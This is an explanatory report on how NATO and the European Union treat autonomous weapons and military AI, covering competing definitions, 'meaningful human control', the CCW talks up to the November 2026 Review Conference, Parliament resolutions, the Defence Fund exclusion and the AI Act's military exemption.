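# NATO and European Union positions on autonomous weapons and AI in military command

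## Who speaks for NATO and the EU, and what autonomy means in weapons and command

NATO, a military alliance of North American and European states, and the European Union (EU) have each set out how far armed forces may hand decisions about force to two kinds of technology. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that gathers data, ranks targets or proposes plans for a commander, who formally decides. The European Parliament has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2014, and EU law restricts public money for developing them. NATO has not sought a ban; it adopted principles for the use of AI in 2021 and a plan for autonomous systems in 2022. How these positions affect an army depends first on which bodies can make binding rules, and for whom.

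### Who can bind whom

NATO has no legislature and cannot make law for its member states, which it calls Allies. Its members never vote. NATO explains that they instead consult until they reach a decision acceptable to all, both in the North Atlantic Council, the Alliance's main political body, and in every committee below it. The founding treaty of 1949 does not mention this consensus rule. The Swedish defence research agency FOI (2024) describes it as a set of practices that became part of NATO's culture. The Allies, now 32, have put the rule in writing only for the admission of new members, according to the Atlantic Council's *NATO's decision process has an Achilles' heel*.

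A strategy or set of principles adopted this way is a political commitment. Every Allied government, including the United States, has agreed to it, so it influences planning, procurement and common standards. But no court enforces it, and an Ally that departs from it faces only pressure from the other Allies. Because any one government can keep a sentence out, a NATO text on autonomy can be no stricter than its least willing member will accept.

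The EU is harder to describe, because several institutions speak in its name with very different powers. The Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member governments) normally adopt regulations together. These are directly binding law in all 27 member states, and courts enforce them. The Parliament can also pass resolutions on its own initiative to state its opinion and urge the governments or the European Commission to act, but these are not binding. Defence rests mainly with the governments, which must generally decide unanimously. Those decisions commit them, but the EU's treaties exclude legislation from foreign and defence policy and leave national security to each state. The Parliament therefore cannot turn its call for a ban into a law for national armies. EU legislation affects weapons indirectly, for instance through conditions on research funding.

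NATO and the EU share most of their members. The Council of the EU's *EU-NATO cooperation* lists 23 states that belong to both. Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta are only in the EU, while nine Allies, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Türkiye, are outside it. According to NATO's *Relations with the European Union*, each of the 23 has "a single set of forces". Poland, for example, draws on the same stock of drones for EU and NATO missions. A binding EU rule on what Polish forces may use would therefore still apply to them in a NATO operation, where they might fight beside American units under no such rule. The same 23 governments also hold a veto in both organisations, so a gap between the two organisations' positions arises partly because the same government accepts different things in each.

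### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve official definitions from states and international organisations, dating from 2012 to 2020. The clearest of these focus on what specialists call the critical functions, selecting and attacking targets, rather than on navigation or other functions. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that performs both critical functions without human intervention, and it counts searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as part of selecting. Its definition covers a deck-mounted gun that chooses its own targets, but not an aircraft that flies itself to a battlefield and then waits for an operator to choose a target. The United States definition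 of 2012 is close to the Red Cross one and expressly includes weapons that their operators can override.

Other governments required much more of a system before they would call it autonomous. The United Kingdom reserved the word for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". France required a total absence of human supervision and added that such weapons "do not currently exist". China listed five characteristics, one of which was that the weapon cannot be stopped once it has started. Taddeo and Blanchard object that a government using such a definition can renounce autonomous weapons without giving up anything it owns or is building, because no machine has the abilities the definition requires. Some of these positions have since changed, but the objection still holds for any definition of this kind.

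Three existing weapons show how much hangs on the wording.

- **A fire-and-forget missile.** An operator picks a target, and the missile homes in on it unaided. Under the Pentagon's definitions, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports, this is a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person made the selection. Hardly any proposed ban would touch it.
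- **The Phalanx gun**, which several Allied navies mount on warships. In automatic mode it detects an incoming missile, tracks it and opens fire while the crew watches. The Red Cross and American definitions both cover it, so a ban in those terms, without exceptions, would cost many ships their last defence against missiles. The Dutch definition of 2017 covers only attacks that no person can stop after launch. It leaves out Phalanx, and with it the similar Goalkeeper gun on Dutch ships.
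- **The Harpy**, an Israeli munition that circles over an area, finds a radar by its emissions and dives into it. Türkiye is among its buyers. Nobody confirms the target. The Red Cross, American and Dutch definitions all cover it; the old French and British ones do not.

A landmine also kills without a human decision at the moment of attack. Taddeo and Blanchard classify it as automatic rather than autonomous because it reacts to a trigger and pursues no goal. The American policy explicitly excludes mines.

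NATO's own glossary does little to clarify what autonomy means in weapons. It defines an autonomous system as one that "decides and acts to accomplish desired goals" on the basis of acquired knowledge and situational awareness, by a course of action that may be unpredictable. The entry covers autonomous systems in general, from supply trucks to missiles, and doesn't mention targets or force. Taddeo and Blanchard find it too generic even as a general definition, because it doesn't specify whose goals are meant or how wide the awareness must be. The glossary separately defines automated systems, which follow fixed rules to a predictable result. Phalanx seems to fit that definition, so NATO would call the gun "automated" while the United States calls it "autonomous". In its 2022 plan, NATO still listed a shared characterisation of autonomous systems among the outcomes it hoped to reach.

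States have come closer to a common definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) at the United Nations. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN group of governmental experts on LAWS provisionally describes such a system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The description still covers a weapon if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, or if its users intend it to destroy objects rather than people. The Harpy and Phalanx would both fall within it, although the experts kept open the possibility of excluding certain types of weapon later.

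### From detection to attack

All these definitions concern the weapon, but much of the military use of AI comes earlier, in finding a target and deciding to strike it. One hypothetical example is a brigade headquarters looking for enemy artillery.

Drones, radars and radio receivers send in far more material than the staff can look at, so software filters it and flags a shape under some trees. The staff see only what the software flags, so they won't see a gun that it misses. The software then compares the shape with other data and labels it a howitzer, with a confidence score. It ranks the howitzer on a list of targets, which steers the commander's attention. It also proposes a unit to fire and a type of ammunition, and estimates the danger to civilians nearby. A commander, perhaps with a legal adviser, approves or refuses the strike.

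Everything up to the approval of a strike is decision support. After that, an ordinary shell flies to the coordinates that a person approved. If the commander instead sends a loitering munition to search a few square kilometres and strike whatever matches the profile of a howitzer, the machine makes the final selection of the target, and the brigade has used an autonomous weapon.

Only the commander's approval separates the two, and it can become a formality. The commander may have seconds to decide, with a dozen more proposals waiting and no evidence beyond what the software put on the screen. Refusing a high-confidence target may require an explanation when accepting it does not. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own doubts automation bias. The UN experts' draft includes a call for states to reduce this bias, but it applies to weapons that act without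 an operator's intervention, so it does not cover a strike that an officer approved with one click.

The political scientist Heather Roff, whose criticism of the American definition Taddeo and Blanchard take up, saw part of this problem in the word "select", which may or may not include detection. If it does not, a reader will assume that a person did the detecting and will not ask what the machine left out. Taddeo and Blanchard propose specifying which steps in the use of force a system performs and under what degree of human control, which none of the twelve official definitions does.

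They also insist on distinguishing autonomy from control. A weapon may be able to act entirely alone and still operate under tight human limits on place, time and type of target. The brigade's case implies that a strike can also involve very little human control without using an autonomous weapon.

### Two standards of human involvement

Two competing phrases describe how much human involvement is enough. The European Parliament uses "meaningful human control", meaning that a person must have real control over the critical functions. United States policy uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not specify how closely a person must be involved.

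The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", comes from a 2012 Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons. The current version, the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), still requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise such judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a ban, objects that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate or who determines it. The vagueness is deliberate in the sense that the directive sets out a procedure for approving weapons, not a list of forbidden ones. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. In 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive,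 Tan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

The think tank CNAS (2023) calls the phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the UN, and American diplomats have defended it strongly. In the 2019 talks, most states spoke of "human control". The United States and Australia replied that people can read "control" in different and even contradictory ways, and the expert group removed "human control" as a stand-alone term from its report at American insistence. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin record both the argument and the deletion in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The experts' later draft uses a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

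The American objection has some force, because an officer who clicks "approve" on every proposal literally controls the strike but exercises no judgment. "Meaningful" is also no better defined than "appropriate". But the Parliament's standard requires a minimum of human control, and the American one does not. A commander who sends a Harpy against an area full of enemy radars has exercised judgment about the place, the hour and the kind of target, which may well be enough under the American standard. Under the Parliament's standard, somebody would still have to show who controlled the choice of one radar over another.

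### The CCW and its 2019 guiding principles

The forum for this dispute is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that opened for signature in 1981. The convention contains general provisions, and its five protocols cover particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 they have done so in a group of governmental experts that any party may join. According to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, the convention has 128 parties. They include Russia and the United States.

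The parties decide by consensus, as NATO does, but they lack the common interests of an alliance. A single state can hold up even the timetable. In 2019 almost every government wanted thirty days of meetings over the following two years, and Russia alone wanted twenty. The parties settled on ten days in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021. Seven years after that dispute, under the same rule, they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is still undecided (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

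The CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles in November 2019, as an annex to the report of their annual meeting. Unlike a protocol, the principles create no new legal duties. The main ones are that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States should keep such weapons within a responsible chain of command, assess and reduce their risks, and consider the danger of hacking and of terrorists acquiring them. They must also determine, in accordance with their existing obligations, whether international law would forbid a new weapon. Those obligations differ among NATO members, because the duty to review new weapons comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that the United States and Türkiye have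 not ratified. The Pentagon still conducts such reviews as a matter of its own policy.

Only one of the principles bears directly on human control, and it is the loosest. Under it, human–machine interaction "may take various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that the weapon's use complies with the law. How much interaction is needed, and when, depends on factors such as the "operational context". In its line-by-line *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), the British disarmament group Article 36 treats this principle as a useful placeholder for future work. The group points out that "operational context" could mean the circumstances of one attack or merely that a system will be used at sea. It dismisses the principle on humanitarian law as adding nothing, since no state had argued the contrary. It also notes that the principles leave out human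 rights law, which governs force outside armed conflict.

The principles do not define an autonomous weapon, prohibit anything or settle whether a treaty should follow. France and Germany nonetheless presented them, unchanged, as a political declaration in their own right. NATO committed in its 2022 plan to "align" with them. An Ally can honour that commitment and still buy the Harpy, so long as it keeps the weapon under a responsible command and within the law of war.

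## The European Parliament's calls for a ban and the UN treaty talks, 2014 to 2026

The European Parliament first called for a ban on autonomous weapons on 27 February 2014, in a resolution on armed drones that passed by 534 votes to 49. One clause, quoted in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018), urged the EU's governments and its foreign policy chief, the High Representative, to ban "fully autonomous weapons which enable strikes to be carried out without human intervention". On a generous reading, that wording would ban very little, since a person who launches a Harpy loitering munition has intervened.

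By July 2018 the Parliament had changed its test for a ban from human intervention to human control. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe*, members voted 390 to 103, with 110 abstentions, for a text that sought a ban on weapons "that lack human control over the use of force". Two months later they adopted a resolution specifically on autonomous weapons.

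### The resolution of September 2018

The resolution of 12 September 2018 passed by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. The Greens had initiated it, according to their press release *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (2018). A joint text from six political groups, ranging from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) to the far left, replaced the seven separate motions listed in Parltrack's procedure file (2018).

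The joint text defines LAWS as weapons "without meaningful human control over the critical functions" of selecting and attacking individual targets. The Parliament therefore does not count a weapon that selects its own targets as a LAWS if a person keeps meaningful control over it, although the Red Cross and the Pentagon would class that weapon as autonomous. A ban on LAWS in this sense would cover fewer weapons than the slogan "killer robots" suggests, and how many fewer depends on how "meaningful" is interpreted.

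The Parliament made two main requests to the High Representative and the governments. It wanted the EU to adopt a common position before the CCW's meeting in November 2018. That position was to ensure meaningful human control "including during deployment" (quoted in Conn, 2018, *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*). This wording requires somebody to stay in control once the weapon is in the field, whereas the Dutch government considered good programming before deployment to be enough.

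The Parliament's other request was that governments work towards negotiations on "a legally binding instrument prohibiting lethal autonomous weapon systems". *Crunch Time* (2019), a survey of European positions by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, quotes the same passage. The Parliament also stressed that nobody should produce such weapons, and it wanted them kept out of the European Defence Fund. The fund's 2021 regulation does exclude them, and Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, calls the regulation the first binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons.

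The Parliament's official summary, *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), records its view that no weapon then in use by EU forces was a LAWS, so a ban would not have affected existing weapons such as the Dutch navy's Goalkeeper guns. This view is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same summary, which says LAWS range from "missiles capable of selective targeting" to learning machines that decide whom, when and where to fight. European forces already had missiles that could tell one kind of target from another. Presumably the Parliament thought that the people firing them exercised enough control, but it did not explain how much control was enough.

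The EPP, then the largest group, had first proposed a much more permissive definition. *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (Gahler, Preda and colleagues, 2018) would have called a weapon autonomous only if its makers designed it to "modify its own in-built logic", disregard its original task and change its rules of engagement without a human. No commander would want such a weapon, so Taddeo and Blanchard's objection to the old British and French definitions applies here too. The Harpy follows a fixed profile, so it would have stayed legal.

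The motion also excluded from LAWS any weapons designed to protect ships, troops or populations against fast threats such as missiles, though it said a human operator should decide whether to fire on an aircraft with people in it. It counted human control as meaningful if the operator could change the weapon's task or break off an attack, so an operator could have meaningful control without ever choosing a target. The motion asked for a common EU position but not for a treaty, and it warned that too many self-imposed restrictions risked "losing a technological edge" if other powers did not accept similar ones. It also asked for a copy to be sent to NATO's Secretary General.

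The EPP then signed the joint text, including its demand for a treaty. The 566 votes therefore probably include many members who would have preferred a narrower definition and no ban. In the debate, most speakers supported the resolution, but members again raised the security risk to the EU if it gave up these weapons and others did not (Psaledakis, 2018). Bodil Valero, the Greens' security spokesperson, said that the weapons "must be banned internationally".

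The EPP had warned against Europe disarming alone, which the joint text did not propose. An international ban would answer the EPP's objection if the EU's rivals joined it. But Conn notes that the United States, Russia, South Korea and Israel had taken the strongest stands against a ban at the CCW talks the month before. With Russia opposed, a treaty might have left Europe in much the same position as disarming alone.

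### The resolution of January 2021

On 20 January 2021 the Parliament passed a second long text, on the civil and military uses of AI, by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. The smaller majority is weak evidence that members had become less supportive of a ban. *Artificial intelligence*, the official summary, shows that the same resolution also dealt with facial recognition, social scoring, hospitals and courts. A member could have voted against it because of any of those subjects.

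The adopted text, whose official Bulgarian version is the European Parliament's *Изкуствен интелект* (2021), went further than the 2018 text on control and responsibility. It requires that a person be able at all times to correct, halt or disable a military AI system, and that the human responsible for a decision be identifiable. These requirements apply to the whole chain of command. Operators must fully understand the situation and be able to notice when circumstances change and stop an attack, so that forces can distinguish soldiers from civilians and take precautions at every level. Only a human may judge whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate to the military gain. States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible even for effects that nobody intended.

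The resolution also covered decision-support systems, which the 2018 text did not address. The Parliament pointed to the risk that people would base decisions solely on machine-generated data, profiles and recommendations. That risk is close to the case of the brigade commander with a ranked list of targets, which the UN experts' draft does not cover. The Parliament also asked for an independent body to audit high-risk military AI regularly.

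The resolution contradicts itself on prohibition. It repeats Parliament's 2018 definition of LAWS, which excludes weapons under meaningful human control, and calls for a ban on "killer robots". Yet it also says that "LAWS should only be used as a last resort", in the English wording quoted by the defence publisher Janes, and that they are lawful only under human control.

The two parts are consistent only if "LAWS" in the later passages means any weapon able to select and attack targets. On that reading, the Parliament accepted such weapons as a last resort, as long as a person exercises strict control and can take command at any moment. It wanted a ban without exceptions on systems with the "human off the loop", which nobody controls or oversees. So the resolution does not call for a ban on all autonomous weapons, although the press release, *Guidelines for military and non-military use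 of Artificial Intelligence*, announced that the EU needed a strategy "prohibiting lethal autonomous weapon systems".

Several other clauses make sense only for weapons that some states will lawfully own. The Parliament said governments should use LAWS only in specific cases and under authorisation procedures written in advance. It wanted the public, or at least the national parliament, to have access to those procedures, whether or not the state belongs to NATO. It proposed adding LAWS to the weapons covered by the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports, and asked for a ban on giving them human features, so that nobody would confuse people with robots. It also said a military AI system should be able to recognise when a fighter is surrendering, which would be difficult for a weapon such as the Harpy.

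The Parliament also changed what it wanted from a treaty. In 2018 it wanted an instrument "prohibiting" LAWS. In 2021 it recalled that position but described the new instrument mainly as a way to settle definitions, human control and accountability. It conceded that an arms race among the major powers was moving faster than attempts to agree on rules. It also called for more investment in European military AI and for common standards with allies already building AI into their forces.

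The Parliament began to combine calls for a ban with calls for more military AI a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the war cannot explain why it did so. Concern about paying for autonomous weapons has continued since the invasion, at least among the Greens. In October 2026 they issued a press release on keeping lethal autonomous weapons out of AGILE, a newer EU programme for defence innovation.

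### How the governments responded

Federica Mogherini, then High Representative, addressed the Parliament on 11 September 2018, the day before it passed the first of the two resolutions. The EU's diplomatic service summarised her position in *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* (2018). She held that international law applies to all weapons, and that humans must make the decisions on lethal force, control the weapons they use and remain accountable. She also held that the CCW is the right forum and that policy should not hamper civilian research, because much of the technology is dual-use.

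The diplomatic service wrote that the resolution reflected this position, and it did on human control. But Mogherini's four points contain no call for a ban treaty, and they refer the matter to a forum where any one party can block such a treaty. She did say that regulation should define which aspects of the technology are prohibited, and she planned to raise the subject with EU defence ministers.

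The EU could speak for all its members on general principles. Its August 2018 statement to the expert group, *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2018), was on behalf of the Union and its member states, and also named candidate countries, including Türkiye. But the member governments disagreed with one another. Austria wanted to negotiate a binding instrument, while Italy wanted to analyse the potential benefits of autonomy and thought existing law could deal with the concerns. In 2021 the Parliament was still asking for the common position it had wanted by November 2018.

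In later CCW sessions the EU came to support the two-tier approach, under which states would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest. *What Europe can do towards regulating autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Article 36, argues for a similar structure, with prohibitions on certain systems and a positive duty to keep meaningful human control over the others. The approach is attractive to a divided Union because it gives governments that want a ban a ban on some weapons, while still letting governments that want autonomous weapons buy most of them.

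The two-tier approach is narrower than the Parliament's ban. Its first tier covers weapons that cannot be used lawfully, so it mostly spells out existing law. Suppose an air force sends a Harpy over empty desert where every radar belongs to the enemy. The attack may well be lawful, since there are no civilians to mistake for a target. Under the two-tier approach the weapon would be regulated, and states would argue about limits on area and duration. Under the Parliament's definition it would be forbidden if nobody had meaningful control over which radar it struck. The two positions would be closer if the second tier included a strict duty of human control, so that duty has been worth contesting.

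Governments also voted on LAWS in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and asked the UN Secretary-General to collect the views of states. Russia voted against, and Türkiye abstained. A second resolution, in December 2024, passed by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions and set up consultations in New York. The United States had supported the 2023 text, but in November 2025 it joined Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel in voting against a third resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, where 156 states voted in favour. The resolutions are not binding, but the votes show that few countries oppose even a mild text, and that the United States, NATO's most powerful member, has been one of them since 2025.

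### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for their five-yearly Review Conference, which could have opened treaty negotiations. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to the Reuters report *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), published by Chronicle.lu. The Red Cross, supported by the UN Secretary-General and the pope, asked for them within a year.

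Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reports by Politico and NPR. Russia also kept out the observers, including the EU, which was an observer because only its member states are parties to the convention. Delegations talked informally to get around the Russian veto. EU members had to argue for any position the Union had agreed on themselves, and they did not all want the same thing.

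The United States, which had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before, proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, Türkiye, South Korea, Japan and Israel also resisted binding rules. Three of these opponents, the United States, the United Kingdom and Türkiye, were NATO Allies outside the EU. EU governments disagreed about how much of the result should be binding, and several had changed their positions considerably since the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots described them in 2018.

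| Government | Position in 2018 (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots) | Position in November 2026 (Stanciuc) |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiate a binding instrument on meaningful human control | Wanted rules, softened its position in the final hours |
| Belgium | Ignored calls at home to pursue a ban treaty | Wanted rules, softened its position in the final hours |
| Ireland | Thought it "premature" to negotiate new law | Wanted rules, softened its position in the final hours |
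| France | A non-binding declaration as the end goal | A "hybrid document", partly binding |
| Germany | A non-binding declaration as a step towards new law | An "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol |

Belgium and Ireland had come to support roughly what the Parliament asked for in 2018, and France now accepted that part of the outcome should bind states. Germany's position is less clear, because it had once described a declaration as a step toward new law, but in Geneva it avoided a protocol, the one form that would have made the result binding on those who accepted it.

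The chair announced a deal after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, following hours of dispute over a few words. The parties will "elaborate" an instrument on LAWS under international humanitarian law, by consensus, and the expert group will report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. It slightly expands the group's task, from formulating "elements of an instrument" under its 2023 mandate to producing the instrument itself.

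The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". A Brazilian diplomat said the governments that gave way at the end did so because they feared going home with nothing.

Campaigners had hoped for a mandate to negotiate a treaty but got two more years of talks, in which Russia or the United States can still reduce the result to a set of recommendations. Nicole van Rooijen, head of Stop Killer Robots, said the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Campaigners say armed forces have already tested or used such weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, so the rules may take effect only after the weapons are common.

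Some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the CCW, where no single government could block a text. States that were tired of the CCW used such a process for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and agreed on a full ban in 1997. Every EU member eventually joined that treaty, but the United States and Russia never did. Since 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have withdrawn from it, citing the threat from Russia. They argued, as the EPP had in 2018, that a ban endangers states that obey it when a hostile neighbour does not.

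## EU law: the defence funding rule and the AI Act's military exclusion, 2021 to 2026

Besides its non-binding calls for a ban, the European Parliament has helped pass two relevant binding regulations. The regulation that set up the European Defence Fund in 2021 denies EU money to some autonomous weapons. The AI Act of 2024 regulates artificial intelligence across the EU economy but excludes military systems.

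### What the Defence Fund will not pay for

The European Defence Fund has €9.45 billion for 2021 to 2027, mostly for weapons research and development by groups of companies and institutes from different countries. Article 10 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) bars the fund from supporting the development of anything that international law prohibits. It also bars funding for the development of lethal autonomous weapons that do not offer "the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and attack targets in "strikes against humans". It still allows funding for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes".

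The word "possibility" makes this test easier to pass than the Parliament's 2018 definition, which depends on whether a person has meaningful control. For example, an armed drone could have a switch that determines whether an operator approves each target or the drone chooses for itself. The project seems eligible because meaningful control is possible, even if an army later sets the drone to choose its own targets. Judging only the design is practical because the fund pays for the development of weapons, not their production or use, so a proposal contains little else to judge.

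The phrase "strikes against humans" narrows the rule further. A European copy of the Harpy would attack radars, though it might well kill their crews. The fund could pay for it if the phrase is read literally, but not if the phrase covers any attack likely to kill people, and the regulation does not specify which reading is right. The UN experts' draft avoids this problem because it also covers weapons meant to destroy objects.

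The defensive exception resembles the one in the EPP's 2018 motion, but it lacks the motion's condition that a human decide whether to fire on crewed aircraft.

Decision-support systems fall outside the exclusion. The regulation requires the Commission to fund projects in fields that include command, control and intelligence systems. Software that ranks targets for a brigade commander could therefore qualify for funding, even if the commander has little time to check its proposals.

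The exclusion also binds only the Commission and those who apply for its money. A government can develop the same weapon at its own expense, and it already pays for much of what the fund supports. The regulation normally limits the EU's share of a prototype to 20 per cent of the eligible costs, or 55 per cent with every available bonus. National governments also still decide whether the results of funded projects can be exported.

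### How the Commission screens projects

The ethics review takes place before anyone signs the funding agreement. Applicants first assess the ethics of their own project. The Commission then screens the proposal on the basis of that self-assessment, with help from independent experts, some of them specialists in defence ethics. If the screening raises serious issues, a fuller assessment may follow, and the funding agreement must set conditions for any sensitive work. The Commission must reject a proposal it considers ethically unacceptable.

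The European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT), a group of campaigning organisations, thinks the procedure relies too heavily on the applicants, whose self-assessments it calls "basically a box-ticking exercise" (ENAAT, 2025). It notes that members of the Parliament and the European Ombudsman have complained about the secrecy of the checks, and it finds it suspicious that the Commission excluded no company from the 2021 funding round. The lack of exclusions is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because it concerns a separate rule on which companies may receive EU money. The complaint about self-assessment is more serious, because whether a drone allows meaningful control depends on details such as how long the operator has to react and what the screen shows, and the applicant knows these far better than the Commission does.

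### Whether the exclusion will outlast 2027

In September 2026 the Parliament adopted the Defence Readiness Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the rules for Europe's arms industry (EPRS, *Plenary round-up*, 2026). The negotiated text changes the fund's award criteria and working methods, and lets it pay for testing weapons at Ukrainian facilities (Council of the European Union, *Offer letter sent to the European Parliament*, 2026). The amendments do not change the exclusion or the ethics screening, so both apply until the fund ends in December 2027.

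The Defence Fund's rule does not automatically apply to other programmes the EU is setting up. One of these is AGILE, which is meant to get new technology to armed forces quickly. Two parliamentary committees adopted their position on AGILE in June 2026, and it covers technologies including AI and robotics, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs back new EU defence innovation programme* (2026). For the same rule to apply, AGILE needs its own exclusion or a reference to the existing one, which helps explain why the Greens were concerned about this in October.

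For the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget, the European Commission proposed replacing the Defence Fund with a much larger European Competitiveness Fund of €234 billion, including €125 billion for resilience, security, defence and space. The proposal would repeal the Defence Fund's regulation, including its funding exclusion.

The general eligibility rule in the European Commission's proposal, *Establishing the European Competitiveness Fund ('ECF')* (2025), bars activities prohibited by EU law, applicable international law or the national law of every member state. It does not name autonomous weapons, and no treaty bans them as a class, so the rule would not exclude most of them. It would cover anything prohibited by a binding treaty that came out of the UN talks, but the experts in those talks are not due to report until 2028, the year the new fund is supposed to start.

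The Council of the European Union's *Revised Presidency text on Chapter VII section 2 (Defence)* (2026), the governments' April draft of the defence section, contains neither the exclusion nor the ethics screening. The omission does not prove that governments want to drop them, since a clause elsewhere in the regulation could have the same effect. In June the governments settled most of their negotiating position in the Council's *Partial general approach* (2026), which keeps the repeal. They said their changes would bring the new defence rules into line with the existing fund, according to The Brussels Times' *EU advances plan to consolidate funding tools, pushing clean tech, defence* (2026). Their example was more government control over who gets the money, rather than limits on weapons.

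The Commission could also write the exclusion into the new fund's work programmes, which can add eligibility criteria under the proposal. This would offer weaker protection, because a later work programme could leave the exclusion out. The Parliament has to agree to the final regulation, so it can insist on a permanent clause in it.

### How the AI Act came to exclude defence

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few uses and requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, check their data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Article 2(3) exempts systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption also covers systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes. A European headquarters could therefore receive target lists from software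 running in the United States without the Act applying.

The Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. In the position they adopted in the Council in December 2022, the member governments extended the exemption to defence and national security, and applied it whether a public body or a private company did the work. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou in Verfassungsblog, traces this wording to almost identical text in the governments' 2021 position on a proposed law about privacy in electronic communications, which never passed.

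The final article combines the governments' three purposes with the Commission's word "exclusively", which the governments' text had left out. The opening sentence of Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, still lacks the word. Recitals guide interpretation but cannot override an article, so the "exclusively" condition still applies.

*Recital 24* of the EU AI Act gives two reasons for excluding military systems. First, the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state and set separate rules for defence policy. Second, defence is subject to public international law, which the recital calls "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. The recital bases the exclusion for national security on member states' sole responsibility, the operational needs of the agencies, and the national rules that already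 govern them.

The EU's limited legal powers over defence explain why it did not regulate how armies fight, but they are a less convincing reason for having no rules on the sale of military AI. The EU does legislate for the arms industry, for example through the Defence Fund. Its 2026 simplification package rests partly on the power to regulate the internal market, which is also a legal basis of the AI Act.

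The argument from international law is better but incomplete. The AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and even a weapon that works perfectly kills people. The law of war is designed for that situation. It requires that targets be lawful and that harm to civilians not be excessive, but it has no equivalent of the Act's detailed duties to check training data or keep logs before a product goes on sale.

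### One system and the word "exclusively"

The AI Act does not apply to a program that recognises people and vehicles in drone footage if a company builds it for one army and sells it to nobody else. This exclusion covers both the sale and the army's use of the program. Many systems funded by the Defence Fund will start outside the Act in the same way, because the fund's research projects must have "an exclusive focus on defence applications".

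If the army then lends the program to the border police to spot people crossing at night, the Act applies, because Recital 24 covers military systems used for law enforcement, public security or civilian purposes, even temporarily. The border police, not the company, must make sure that the program complies, which could be difficult if the company never documented its training data as the Act requires. A ministry might be tempted to describe the border operation as national security instead, in which case the Act would not apply.

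If the company sells the program to both the army and the police from the outset, its purpose is not exclusively military, and the company must make it comply with the Act. The army may still use it for military purposes without following the Act's rules for users. The company can sell one compliant version to both customers or maintain a second version for the army. According to Verfassungsblog, the cost of separate versions is likely to discourage companies from building systems solely to escape the Act. This seems plausible for translation or image-search software, which has many civilian buyers, but less so for a program that guides munitions, since the army would be its only customer anyway.

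If an army buys a commercial image-recognition program and installs it on a drone, the Act does not cover that use, whether or not the army modifies the program. The seller's duties towards its civilian customers do not change.

The program might also run on a general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which developers adapt to many tasks. The Act has separate rules for companies that put such models on the EU market. Among other duties, they must document the models and, for the most powerful ones, assess serious risks. A company that sells its model to any customer still has these duties when one of those customers is an army, but the army's targeting program, built on top of the model, is exempt.

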